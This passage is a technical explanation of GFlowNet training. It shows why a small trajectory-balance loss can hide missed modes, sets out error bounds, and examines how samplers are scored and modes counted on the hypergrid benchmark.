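A hand-calculated example shows how small the loss can get. Suppose there are only two finished objects, A and B, each with reward 1 and each one step from the start. The true Z is 2, and a correct sampler picks each object half the time. Our sampler picks B with probability 0.000001, and its estimate of Z is 1. The two log-ratios are

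$$\delta(A) = \ln\frac{1 \times 0.999999}{1} \approx -0.000001, \qquad \delta(B) = \ln\frac{1 \times 0.000001}{1} \approx -13.8.$$

The loss on B is 13.8², or about 191, but B comes up only once in a million samples, so the average on-policy loss is about 0.0002. The total variation error is still 0.499999.

A training curve would usually show a loss even smaller than that average. A batch of 1,024 trajectories contains B only about once in a thousand updates, and in the other 999 or so, the measured loss is around 10⁻¹².

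Training would produce almost exactly the estimate Z = 1, since log Z would settle at a value that gives a Z of about 1.00001. More generally, suppose a sampler covers some of the objects in the right proportions and omits the rest. Every trajectory it draws then satisfies the balance condition if Z_θ equals the total reward of the covered objects. With that value, the loss on the sampler's own trajectories is zero, even though it has missed the other objects.

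A correct Z would give the problem away. With Z fixed at 2, δ(A) is ln 2, or 0.69, so almost every trajectory has a loss of 0.48. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024), in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, proved that if Z is known,

$$\text{TV} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_F}\big[\delta(\tau)^2\big]\Big)^{1/4}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.59 and the true error is 0.50. If we ignored the condition and used the learned Z, the same formula would give 0.08.

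### The reverse KL divergence

On-policy training tolerates the missing mode because of the quantity it minimises. Write P_F(τ) for the probability that the sampler follows trajectory τ. The target for τ is

$$\pi(\tau) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t),$$

which is the probability of drawing x in proportion to its reward and then walking back to the start along τ. The log-ratio in the loss splits into two parts:

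$$\delta(\tau) = \ln\frac{P_F(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)} + \ln\frac{Z_\theta}{Z}.$$

The second part is the same for every trajectory. For a fixed P_B and trajectories from the current policy, the average gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_F}\big[\nabla \delta^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_F}\big[\delta\,\nabla \ln P_F(\tau)\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_F}\Big[\ln\frac{P_F(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,\nabla \ln P_F(\tau)\Big].$$

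The constant drops out in the last step because ∇ ln P_F averages to zero over the sampler's own trajectories. Now take the reverse KL divergence, the average of ln(P_F/π) over the sampler's own trajectories. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\,\text{KL}(P_F \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_\tau \nabla P_F(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P_F(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)} + \sum_\tau \nabla P_F(\tau),$$

where the second sum is again zero. Since ∇P_F = P_F ∇ ln P_F, the first sum is half the average TB gradient. Whitammer and colleagues proved this equality in their work on variational inference, and Zimmermann, Lindsten and colleagues (2022), in *A Variational Perspective on Generative Flow Networks*, derived it independently. It holds for the forward policy only. If P_B is trainable, TB and the reverse KL divergence push P_B in different directions.

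The divergence averages over the sampler's own trajectories, so it can stay small even when the sampler misses modes. If a sampler omits modes that hold a share m of the reward and gets everything else right, then P_F(τ) = π(τ)/(1 − m) on every trajectory it takes, and the divergence is −ln(1 − m). This is 0.69 when the sampler omits half the reward and 0.01 when it omits 1%. The forward KL divergence averages over the target instead and has no such bound. It is 6.2 in the two-mode example and grows without limit as the sampler's probability of B approaches zero. But estimating it requires samples from the target, which we do not have.

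The split of δ also shows how far off the learned Z is. ln Z_θ settles where δ averages zero, at ln Z − KL(P_F ‖ π), so it is too low by exactly the KL divergence. The average loss is then only the variance of ln(P_F/π). The next table, also calculated by hand, gives these quantities for the two-mode example at different probabilities of B.

| Probability of B | Learned Z | Average on-policy loss | Reverse KL | TV error |
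|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.499 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A loss of about 0.04 or 0.05 can occur both when B's weight is slightly wrong and when the sampler has almost completely lost B. The loss peaks at 0.44, when B has a probability of about 0.08. As a sampler loses B, its loss therefore rises temporarily and then goes through a long decline, which is easy to mistake for recovery. If the sampler later regains B, the loss rises at first even though the distribution is improving. The loss can rise during training because on-policy training descends the KL divergence, not the average loss that we plot.

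Whitammer and colleagues tested the equality on a problem where the true distribution can be computed. Their sampler built diagrams of which variables influence which, adding one arrow at a time. Five variables allow about 29,000 diagrams. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sampler's distribution and the true one, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.28 for on-policy TB and 0.31 for direct minimisation of the reverse KL divergence. That difference is within the spread between runs. With off-policy training trajectories, TB reached 0.0005.

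### A plateau, not an optimum

A collapsed sampler looks as if it has converged on a wrong answer, but no wrong answer is stable in the two-mode example. Let the policy be a softmax, which exponentiates one score for each object and normalises. If p is the probability of B and b is its score, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{KL}}{\partial b} = p(1-p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is zero only at p = 1/2, since p = 0 and p = 1 would require infinitely large scores. Everywhere else, the average update moves p towards 1/2. But at p = 0.000001, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the average TB gradient to only 0.00003. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, recovering B would take about 200,000 updates, or 200 million trajectories in batches of 1,024.

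Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved more generally that if the program stores a separate value for each state or action, as in this example, any point where the gradient is zero gives the correct sampler, provided the training data cover every trajectory on which the sampler and the target disagree. But a neural network may stop improving before it reaches the correct sampler because no small change to its parameters removes the remaining error.

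A nearly zero gradient is also much weaker evidence than a zero one, because the bound on the sampler's error in their proof multiplies the size of the gradient by a factor that depends on how strongly the training data constrain each direction in which the parameters can move. In the two-mode example this factor is about 700,000, so we would need a gradient far below one millionth to conclude that the sampler is accurate. Hu and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks as 1/√T over T updates, down to a floor set by what the network cannot represent. That proof assumes that coverage and conditioning stay within fixed limits throughout training, and this assumption fails when a mode collapses.

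### More samples from the same policy

Off-policy training can remove the problem, but only for modes that the training trajectories reach. If half of them led to B, the average loss in the example would rise from 0.0002 to 95, and the sampler would recover B within a few updates. However, we would need to know about B already to choose those trajectories.

Random exploration finds short departures from the sampler's usual trajectories but misses long ones. Suppose each step has three possible actions, and the training policy picks one uniformly at random 5% of the time. An action that the sampler never takes then has a probability of 1/60. A mode that lies behind four such actions in a row is reached about once in 13 million trajectories.

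*Mixture of GFlowNets* makes this argument precise. It defines the reachable set of a policy as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\varepsilon,T} = \{x : \Pr[\text{the policy reaches } x \text{ within } T \text{ steps}] \ge \varepsilon\}.$$

A softmax policy gives every object some probability, but that probability may be too small for the object to be sampled within a realistic budget. Reaching a mode outside the set takes more than 1/ε trajectories on average, and this average grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the way to the mode.

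Larger batches do not reduce the average number of trajectories needed to find B, because every trajectory comes from the same policy. With 64 machines that each draw 1,024 trajectories, B appears about once in 15 updates instead of once in a thousand with one machine, but its first appearance still takes a million trajectories on average. A larger batch also dilutes B's effect on the update. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 and one trajectory per update, a single encounter would multiply the probability of B by about 250. In a batch of 1,024, the same encounter would raise it by about half a percent. *Mixture of GFlowNets* says at one point that no batch size can close the gap. That is too strong by the paper's own definition, since enough samples will eventually reach any mode with positive probability, but the difference hardly matters for a mode behind many unlikely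 steps.

Exploration can also focus on the wrong regions. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows a GFlowNet that explored by taking occasional random actions, but kept sampling from a region it had already learned well and misrepresented other regions of high probability.

### Can the network fill in what it has not visited?

In the discussion so far, the sampler has learned about a mode only by visiting it. If the modes follow a pattern, a neural network may also raise the probability of a mode that the sampler has never visited.

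Krichel and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional grids with nine modes. They hid randomly chosen cells, 48 of 64 on the smallest grid and 675 of 900 on the largest, by excluding from the loss every trajectory that contained a hidden cell. They then computed the sampler's full distribution exactly. Models trained with detailed balance reconstructed the hidden part slightly better than models trained with trajectory balance. Krichel and colleagues suggest that learning a flow for each state helps, but they did not test this.

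Most of these hidden cells probably had visited neighbours, which makes the task easier than finding a distant mode. Krichel and colleagues also hid every cell beyond a certain distance from the starting cell. In one case a DB model put the unseen modes in the right places, but in another it did poorly on cells with a coordinate of 14 or 15, far from anything in its training data.

*Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) found that the functions GFlowNets learn have a structure that makes generalisation easier, but that the models are sensitive to training on fixed datasets or off-policy trajectories. This complicates the case for using off-policy training to fix missed modes. Da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* that their generalisation guarantees weaken as the number of states grows.

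### When a small loss does guarantee a good sampler

A small average loss guarantees little, but a small loss on every trajectory guarantees a lot. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, proved that if |δ(τ)| ≤ c for all trajectories, then

$$\text{TV} \le 1 - e^{-2c}.$$

The proof starts by writing the assumption without logarithms:

$$e^{-c} \;\le\; \frac{Z_\theta\,P_F(\tau)}{Z\,\pi(\tau)} \;\le\; e^{c}.$$

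Multiply through by Zπ(τ) and add up over all trajectories. Both P_F and π sum to 1, so Z_θ lies between Ze^{−c} and Ze^{c}. The left-hand inequality then gives

$$P_F(\tau) \;\ge\; e^{-c}\,\frac{Z}{Z_\theta}\,\pi(\tau) \;\ge\; e^{-2c}\,\pi(\tau).$$

One factor of e^{−c} comes from the error on the trajectory and the other from the error in Z. Summing over the trajectories that end at x shows that the sampler gives every object x at least e^{−2c} times its correct probability. The overlap between the sampler's distribution and the correct one, the sum over x of the smaller of the two probabilities, is therefore at least e^{−2c}. Total variation distance (TV) is 1 minus the overlap, so it is at most 1 − e^{−2c}.

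If the loss is at most 0.01 on every trajectory (c = 0.1), TV is at most 0.18. For c = 1, the upper bound is 0.86, which rules out very little. In the two-mode example, c is 13.8 and the bound is nearly 1.

For detailed balance, the bound depends on the length of the paths. The log-ratio of a whole trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps, so if each step is off by at most c and no path has more than L steps, then TV ≤ 1 − e^{−2Lc}. With 20 steps and c = 0.1, the bound rises from 0.18 to 0.98. Keeping it at 0.18 would require a loss of at most 0.000025 at every step. The bound covers the worst case, in which all the errors along a path have the same sign. In practice they may partly cancel, so the larger bound does not mean that detailed balance trains worse samplers.

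Nobody can check every trajectory in a large problem. *Generative Flow Networks* calls earlier bounds of this kind often impractical because they depend on the largest error over all complete trajectories. Lei and colleagues therefore give a version based on samples. Draw m trajectories from the target π and n from the sampler. If the loss is at most c² on all of them, then with confidence 1 − 2α,

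$$\text{TV} \le e^{2c} - 1 + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{m} + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

With c = 0.1, a thousand trajectories of each kind and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.23. In the two-mode example, half the trajectories from π would end at B and immediately reveal the loss of 191. But sampling from π is the problem we set out to solve. In large problems, Lei and colleagues replace π with a stored set of the best objects found so far. The resulting guarantee covers only the relative weights within that set, which may be missing important modes.

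Hu and colleagues work with the average loss and put the missing information into a coverage factor κ. Let μ be the distribution that supplies the training trajectories, and let ν be proportional to |P_F(τ) − π(τ)|, the disagreement between sampler and target. For TB, their bound is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi) + \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, P) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\delta^2]}, \qquad \kappa = \max_\tau \frac{\nu(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},$$

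where P and π on the left are distributions over finished objects. (The factor 2 is a worst case, and in the two-mode example it is 1.) There, half the disagreement is on B, which supplies a millionth of the training data, so κ is 500,000. The bound comes to 9.8 and the true value is 6.9. The average loss of 0.0002 is informative after all, if we know κ. Computing κ, however, requires knowing where the target differs from the sampler.

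### One more mode can make the loss explode

A large loss is not a reliable sign of a bad sampler either. Lei and colleagues consider a tree in which every state has g children and every path has h steps. All g^h leaves have reward 1 except one, which has a tiny reward ε, and the model fits these rewards perfectly. If that leaf's reward is then raised to 1 and the model is left unchanged, the TV error is only about 1/g^h, because only one leaf's reward has changed. But the loss on the path to that leaf is (ln ε)², which grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

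A tree with three children per state and ten steps has 59,049 leaves, and the TV error is 0.000017. When ε = 0.000001, the loss on the new mode's path is 191, the same as on B in the two-mode example, where the missing mode held half the reward. The loss on a single trajectory depends on the ratio between its correct and actual flow, not on how much of the total reward the sampler misses.

The average on-policy loss stays tiny here too, because the sampler almost never visits the leaf. The spike appears only when exploration, stored data or chance puts the trajectory into a batch. In a batch of 32 where the other 31 log-ratios are about 0.1, the new mode would account for 99.8% of the loss.

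An update like that could damage the sampler's fit to modes it already covers. It raises the probability of every step towards the new mode, including the early steps, which takes probability from all the other branches leaving the same states. It also raises log Z, which makes every well-fitted trajectory look over-sampled until log Z comes down again. Because the parameters are shared, a large update also alters probabilities in states that have nothing to do with the new mode. If an old mode loses enough probability, it ends up on the plateau, where on-policy training will hardly ever correct it. Clipping the gradient limits the size of the step, but the one extreme trajectory still mostly determines its direction.

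Experiments by Lei and colleagues support part of this explanation. On trees, grids and short RNA sequences, the loss from a single trajectory could spike and dominate the loss of a whole batch, and on a medium-sized grid these spikes coincided with large swings in the smoothed loss. The experiments did not isolate how much probability a previously found mode lost after a spike. On the largest grid, training with TB looked smoother than on the medium one because the sampler had settled on one mode and rarely found another.

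### How local errors spread

Some balance errors affect many modes at once. da Silva, Alves and colleagues start from a perfectly balanced network and send a surplus flow e into one state, from which it spreads to the set D of finished objects below. They prove that

$$\frac{e}{Z+e}\Big(1 - \sum_{x \in D}\pi(x)\Big) \;\le\; \text{TV} \;\le\; \frac{e}{Z+e}\Big(1 - \min_{x \in D}\pi(x)\Big).$$

The lower limit applies if the surplus spreads over D in proportion to the rewards, and the upper limit applies if all of it goes to the least likely object in D.

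In a tree with two children per state, ten steps and 1,024 equally good leaves, with the total flow scaled to 1, each branch at the root should carry a flow of 1/2. If one receives 20% too much, the surplus is 0.1 and TV is between 0.045 and 0.091. An edge into a single leaf should carry 1/1,024, and 20% too much there gives a TV of 0.0002. da Silva and colleagues conclude that imbalances near the root can do more harm than those near the end. This holds for equal percentage errors, which are what a log-ratio measures, but not for equal amounts of flow, since a surplus of 0.1 sent to one leaf would do as much damage as the worst case at the root. The standard DB loss gives every step the same weight, so it penalizes the two 20% errors equally. Mode coverage suffers most from too little flow at an early step, because every mode in that branch is then undersampled.

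### What graph networks cannot represent

Some errors remain no matter how long the network trains, because it cannot represent the right policy. Samplers that build molecules and other graphs often use a graph neural network, which describes each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. Two nodes whose surroundings look the same at every stage receive the same description, even if they play different roles in the graph. da Silva and colleagues proved that GFlowNets with such networks that build trees (graphs without loops) one edge at a time can approximate any distribution over them. They also constructed simple cases with other graphs in which no such GFlowNet can sample correctly.

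A ring of six identical nodes shows how this can happen. (This example is illustrative and does not come from their paper.) Suppose the next action adds one edge across the ring. Six of the possible edges cut off a triangle, and three divide the ring into two squares. Every node has the same description, so a policy that scores an edge from the descriptions of its two ends gives all nine edges the same probability. It produces the triangle graph two thirds of the time, whatever the rewards are. If the two results have equal rewards and training ends there, the TV error is 1/6, and the average on-policy loss cannot fall below about 0.11. The error shows up in the loss in this case because the sampler keeps visiting both results. da Silva and colleagues propose giving the policy the graph that each action would produce before it chooses, which is enough here because the network can distinguish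 a graph with a triangle from one without.

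## The hypergrid benchmark and how modes are counted on it

The hypergrid is a D-dimensional version of the small grids in the earlier examples, with side H and high reward near its corners. Bengio and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to compare trained samplers with the true distribution. On a grid of a few thousand cells, a computer can sum all the rewards to get Z and each π(x) exactly. The hypergrid is now the standard test for GFlowNet losses, but researchers score it in several ways, and the same sampler can do well on one score and poorly on another.

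### Rules and reward

A state is a list of D whole numbers from 0 to H − 1. As on the small grids, the builder starts at the origin and at each step either raises one coordinate by 1 or stops. Whitammer and colleagues give the reward as

$$R(s) = R_0 + 0.5\prod_{d=1}^{D}\mathbb{I}\big[0.25 < a_d \le 0.5\big] + 2\prod_{d=1}^{D}\mathbb{I}\big[0.3 < a_d < 0.4\big], \qquad a_d = \left|\frac{s^d}{H-1} - 0.5\right|.$$

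Here a_d is the distance of coordinate d from the middle of its axis, as a fraction of the axis's length. It is near 0 in the middle and 0.5 at either end. The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each product equals 1 only if all D coordinates meet its condition.

Every cell receives R0. The second term adds 0.5 if every coordinate lies in the outer quarter at either end of its axis, which creates a plateau in each of the 2^D corners. The third term adds 2 if every coordinate lies in a narrower band within those outer quarters, so each plateau has a peak with reward R0 + 2.5. If even one coordinate lies in the middle half of its axis, the reward is only R0, so wide troughs of low reward separate the plateaus.

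The origin has a_d = 0.5 in every dimension, so it lies on the plateau of one corner. On a four-dimensional grid with H = 8, the nearest peak is at (1,1,1,1), and a policy that picks actions uniformly at random ends there about once in 130 trajectories. A sampler therefore finds its first mode almost immediately, but has to cross a trough to reach any other.

The corners are mirror images of one another. Whitammer and colleagues describe the grid as a test of whether a GFlowNet can infer modes it has not yet visited. A network that has learned 6 is a good value for one coordinate might infer the same for the others. To make this easier, the researchers gave the network a separate input for each possible value of each coordinate.

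### The grid with 4,096 cells

The most common small version has D = 4 and H = 8, and we can work out its whole target by hand. The distances a_d for coordinates 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.50, 0.36, 0.21 and 0.07, and the values 4 to 7 mirror them. The plateau condition therefore holds for 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the peak condition for 1 and 6. That gives 4⁴ = 256 plateau cells, including 2⁴ = 16 peaks, one in each corner. The sum of the rewards is

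$$Z = 4{,}096\,R_0 + 256 \times 0.5 + 16 \times 2 = 160 + 4{,}096\,R_0.$$

The other 3,840 cells have reward R0 each. Their share of the target depends heavily on R0:

| R0 | Z | Low-reward cells | Plateaus without peaks | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 569.6 | 67.4% | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| 0.01 | 201.0 | 19.1% | 60.9% | 20.0% |
| 0.001 | 164.1 | 2.3% | 73.3% | 24.4% |

At R0 = 0.1, a correct sampler draws two thirds of its samples from the troughs. At R0 = 0.001, it almost never stops there, although it still has to pass through them to reach 15 of the 16 corners. Even at this lower R0, three quarters of its samples land on the plateaus around the peaks and only one quarter on the peaks themselves.

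### What H, D and R0 do to the difficulty

Raising H lengthens the trajectories and widens the troughs, while raising D multiplies the number of corners. The next table, whose values were also calculated by hand, compares four grids. Whitammer and colleagues used the first two, which have the same number of cells. The third comes from *gfnx* (Tiapkin, Agarkov and colleagues, 2025) and the fourth from *Mixture of GFlowNets*. The last column gives the average number of increases a correct sampler makes before it stops, which by symmetry is (H − 1)/2 per dimension.

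| Grid | Cells | Plateau cells | Peak cells | Cells across a trough | Average increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 4, H = 8 | 4,096 | 256 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| D = 2, H = 64 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 144 | 32 | 63 |
| D = 4, H = 20 | 160,000 | 10,000 | 256 | 10 | 38 |
| D = 10, H = 10 | 10 billion | 60 million | 1,024 | 4 | 45 |

An untrained policy gives a sense of these distances. If it chooses uniformly among D + 1 actions, it survives n steps without stopping with probability

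$$\left(\frac{D}{D+1}\right)^n,$$

as long as no coordinate has reached its maximum. On the 4,096-cell grid with D = 4, the nearest other plateau begins 6 steps from the origin, and the policy survives that long 26% of the time. The farthest peak, at (6,6,6,6), takes 24 steps, which it survives 0.5% of the time. On the 64-by-64 grid, the nearest other plateau begins 48 steps away, and the chance of surviving 48 steps is about 3.5 in a billion. These are upper limits, since the steps must also go in the right directions. A million trajectories from an untrained policy would almost certainly never leave the first corner's side of the 64-by-64 grid, so the sampler has to learn to make longer trajectories before it can find a second mode.

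R0 determines how strongly training encourages the sampler to cross the trough. At R0 = 0.1, a trough cell should appear one sixth as often as an ordinary plateau cell. Stopping in the trough still earns some reward, and training extends the sampler's reach outward cell by cell. At R0 = 0.001, a trough cell should appear only 1/501 as often as a plateau cell. An early policy that enters the trough visits it far too often, so the log-ratio δ tends to be positive there and the update lowers the probability of the steps that led to it. Until a trajectory reaches the far side, training mostly teaches the sampler to avoid the trough.

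A low R0 also makes the rewards harder to fit. Bengio and colleagues found that their flow-matching losses on the grid with D = 4 and H = 8 rose as R0 fell, though they stayed around 0.001 or less. They argue that it is harder to train a network to output log 0.001 (about −6.9) than log 0.1 (about −2.3), and that on-policy training visits the trough cells a hundred times less often. The factor of a hundred is too high because Z also shrinks when R0 falls, so a correct sampler visits a given trough cell about 29 times less often.

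As the number of dimensions grows, the plateaus occupy a smaller fraction of the grid, so the low-reward troughs can hold most of the target probability even when R0 is small. At R0 = 0.01, the troughs hold 19% of it when D = 4 and H = 8, but 76% when D = 10 and H = 10.

### Measuring the error of the whole distribution

Besides the average that Bengio and colleagues use, papers report the L1 error, as Whitammer and colleagues do, or TV, as Tiapkin and colleagues do. Suppose a sampler on the grid with D = 4, H = 8 and R0 = 0.001 omits one of the 16 corners, which holds 6.1% of the target probability, and samples everything else in proportion to reward. The summed L1 error is then 0.12, TV is 0.061, and the unweighted average error over the cells is 0.00003. A reader who mistook that average for TV would conclude that the sampler is nearly perfect.

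The L1 error for the same failure also depends on R0. A sampler that finds only the first corner, but samples that corner and the troughs in the right proportions, has an L1 error of 1.83 at R0 = 0.001 and 0.61 at R0 = 0.1, although it misses 15 of the 16 modes in both cases. A lower error curve at R0 = 0.1 therefore need not mean that the sampler covers more modes.

The L1 error does not show where the sampler is wrong. An error of 0.12 can come from a sampler that misses one corner, or from one that covers every corner but oversamples the states holding half the probability by 12% and undersamples the rest by 12%. The difference matters to a chemist who wants varied candidates.

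The choice of samples can also distort the counts. Whitammer and colleagues and Tiapkin and colleagues both compare the target with the last 200,000 states visited in training. With batches of 16, those states come from 12,500 successive versions of the policy, which is a fifth of a run of one million trajectories. The counts therefore still include a corner that the sampler stopped visiting near the end of the window, and they give too little weight to a corner it has just found.

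On a small grid we can compute the current policy's distribution exactly instead of sampling, as Krichel and colleagues did in the hidden-cell experiments. The calculation is the same as on the 2-by-2 grid and takes one evaluation of the network per cell. This is quick for 4,096 cells but hardly practical for 10 billion.

### The noise floor

Even a perfect sampler has a positive L1 error when the error is measured from a finite sample, because the sample includes noise. If we draw 200,000 cells from the target itself, the counts will not match the expected counts exactly, and the absolute differences add up. A training curve that levels off above zero may therefore already have reached the lowest error it can.

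The average error of a perfect sampler is the noise floor. Tiapkin and colleagues report it alongside their results, using an exact sampler, which is easy to build when the grid is small enough to list. To compute the floor:

1. Calculate π(x) for every cell from the reward formula.
2. Draw n cells independently from π, where n is the sample size used for the trained sampler.
3. Compute the same error measure from these draws.
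4. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

For independent draws, one can also estimate the floor without simulation. The observed frequency of a cell differs from its true probability by an average of roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{\pi(x)\,(1-\pi(x))}{n}}$$

if the cell expects more than a few visits. If it expects fewer than one, the average difference is at most 2π(x), and close to that for very rare cells. Summing over the cells gives these floors for n = 200,000, with the exact average difference used for the cells that expect few visits:

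| Grid | R0 | L1 floor | TV floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 4, H = 8 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.053 |
| D = 4, H = 8 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.036 |
| D = 4, H = 8 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.022 |
| D = 4, H = 20 | 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The floor is higher at R0 = 0.1 because the target is spread over more cells. At that setting, a perfect sampler's expected count in each of the 3,840 trough cells is 35 visits, and the actual count differs from this by about 5 on average. These differences account for most of the total. On the larger grid with H = 20, even a perfect sampler has an expected TV of 0.11, but the same value on the smaller grid with the same R0 would indicate a real error. When the expected count is high in most cells, quadrupling the sample size halves the floor.

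Subtracting the noise floor from a measured error underestimates the true error. In cells where the sampler's probability is clearly wrong, random deviations above and below it largely cancel, so noise adds little to the absolute difference. It is safer to report both the measured error and the floor, or to compute the policy's distribution exactly.

### Counting modes

Bengio and colleagues also count the modes that a method has visited at least once. This count shows whether the search has reached every mode, and it does not depend on how the troughs are weighted. But like any record of the states visited in training, it includes modes that the sampler has since lost and does not account for the modes' weights.

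After a long run on the usual small grid, the mode count can be almost meaningless, because even an untrained uniform policy can find every mode. The hardest peaks for it to hit have three coordinates at 6 and one at 1, and it ends at a given one of these about once in 290,000 trajectories. By hand calculation, its chance of visiting all 16 peaks in a million trajectories is about 85%. Yet it stops at the origin in a fifth of its trajectories, while the correct share at R0 = 0.001 is 0.3%. How quickly a method finds the modes is more informative, so Bengio and colleagues plot the count against the number of states visited.

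The number of modes found during training can differ from the number the trained sampler produces. *Mixture of GFlowNets*, which trains several networks together, counts every distinct mode that any of them has found so far. This makes sense when the goal is to collect good objects and each reward evaluation takes a lot of resources. To measure the finished sampler, we have to freeze the policy, draw a stated number of new samples and count the modes in those. The share of samples in each mode is more informative than the count. By symmetry, every corner should receive the same share, so at R0 = 0.001 a correct sampler on the small grid puts about 610 of 10,000 draws in each corner. A corner with 5 draws would count as found, although the sampler rarely reaches it.

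On large grids, even a perfect sampler rarely produces a mode. Take D = 10, H = 10 and R0 = 0.01, where the modes are the 1,024 peak cells. The partition function is

$$Z = 0.01 \times 10^{10} + 0.5 \times 6^{10} + 2 \times 2^{10} \approx 130 \text{ million},$$

and the peaks have a total reward of 1,024 × 2.51, or about 2,570. That is 0.002% of Z. A perfect sampler meets a mode about once in 50,000 draws, so in a million draws it would find about 20 of them. A sampler that found 500 modes in those million draws would be far better at discovery and would be sampling the wrong distribution. The number of modes visited on this grid therefore measures discovery, not proportional sampling.

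The trajectory budget matters for the same reason. *Mixture of GFlowNets* compares methods after 262 million trajectories. With that many draws, a perfect sampler would hit each mode about five times on average and miss six or seven of the 1,024. But a GFlowNet in training starts far from the target distribution, so its mode count depends on both how it explores and what it finally learns.

Lowering R0 does not remove the discrepancy. In a separate check with H = 7 and R0 = 10⁻⁸, *Mixture of GFlowNets* calculates that 99.26% of the target still lies outside the 1,024 modes. Because the background reward is almost zero, nearly all of this probability is on the plateaus, which have about a thousand cells for every peak.

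Researchers also disagree on what counts as one mode. Bengio and colleagues count 2^D modes, one per corner. The PyTorch library torchgfn, in its *gfn.gym.hypergrid* module, counts every cell whose reward reaches R0 + 0.5 + 2 as a separate mode. The two rules agree when H = 8, because each corner then has a single peak cell. On the 64-by-64 grid, each corner has 36 peak cells, so the first rule gives 4 modes and the second gives 144. A sampler that found one peak cell in every corner would score 4 out of 4 under the first rule and 4 out of 144 under the second.

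torchgfn identifies each cell by a single integer. Its documentation describes a bug in which these integers overflowed on very large grids, so different cells could receive the same number. This would make a count of distinct modes too low. The library now uses integers of unlimited size for such grids.

### Changes to the formula

Bengio and colleagues print the formula with each coordinate divided by H rather than H − 1. On a grid with H = 8, only the coordinate values 0, 1 and 7 would then meet the plateau condition, and the far corner cell would be a peak. With D = 4, there would be 81 plateau cells instead of 256. However, their appendix describes (6,6) as a mode of the 8-by-8 grid, which is true only with H − 1, so their experiments probably used the form that later papers print.

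The heights of the plateaus and peaks can vary too. torchgfn offers five presets for the original landscape that change the relative size of the second and third terms. The check with H = 7 used one of these presets, and its modes hold 0.74% of the target, whereas weights of 0.5 and 2 on those terms would give 0.49%. Two papers described as using the original reward may therefore have different targets, and their scores are comparable only if D, H and all three reward constants match.

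### Newer landscapes

In the original landscape, the reward follows the same pattern along every axis, so a sampler that learns the pattern on one axis has learned it for all of them. Newer reward functions keep the same moves but change where the reward lies, to test other abilities. *Mixture of GFlowNets* uses five of these functions, with D = 10 and H = 16.

The cosine landscape has about eight ripples along each axis, which get lower with distance from the centre. It tests whether a sampler can learn a repeating pattern of peaks of different heights. A cell counts as a mode if its reward exceeds a threshold based on a chosen fraction of the highest value along each axis, so the number of modes depends on that fraction.

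The sparse landscape tests exploration when the reward gives almost no guidance. Its modes are single cells in which every coordinate is either 1 or H − 2, and every other cell has a tiny reward. Excluding the cell where every coordinate is 1 removes the easy mode near the origin and leaves 1,023 modes. The nearest is 23 steps from the origin, with no surrounding plateau to guide exploration toward it.

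The other three landscapes reward a cell in tiers. A cell earns a tier's bonus only if it also satisfies the rules of every lower tier, and the modes are cells that satisfy the rules of enough tiers.

In the bitwise XOR landscape, the rules concern the binary digits of the coordinates. The simplest rule requires an even number of ones in each digit position across the coordinates. The coordinates 3, 5 and 6, or 011, 101 and 110 in binary, satisfy it because each position contains two ones. Changing any single coordinate breaks the rule, so the neighbours of a mode are never modes, and the reward has no slope for a sampler to follow. torchgfn describes this as a test of rule reuse, since a sampler that has learned the parity calculation at one tier can apply it at stricter tiers. With D = 10 and H = 16, the presets range from about 4.3 billion modes to 16.

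The coprime landscape tests whether a sampler can combine different kinds of knowledge. It adds 1 to each coordinate, and the first tier requires the resulting numbers to have only certain prime factors, such as 2, 3 and 5. Higher tiers limit how often a prime may occur in each number, require chosen pairs of numbers to have no common factor above 1, and may fix the least common multiple of all the numbers. If only 2, 3 and 5 are allowed and none may occur more than twice, 10 of the 16 values on each axis pass.

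The conditional multiscale reward splits each coordinate into digits, and the allowed values of a finer digit depend on the coarser ones, so the sampler has to learn a hierarchy. In one version with two-valued digits and D = 10, about a billion cells pass the first tier, about a million the second and 1,024 the third. Cells near the origin pass the coarsest tier automatically, which gives the sampler an early signal. torchgfn's default threshold for a mode is the lowest tier that fewer than 10% of cells pass, so the definition of a mode can change with the number of dimensions.

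torchgfn also includes landscapes that can serve as controls. In the random one, each cell is a mode with a fixed probability regardless of its position, so there is nothing to generalise from. By the argument in *GFlowNet Foundations*, a GFlowNet should lose most of its advantage over MCMC there. The corrupted landscape starts from a structured reward and moves between 10% and 90% of each tier's bonuses to random places. Comparing a sampler's results across these levels would show how much it relies on structure.

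### Faster tests

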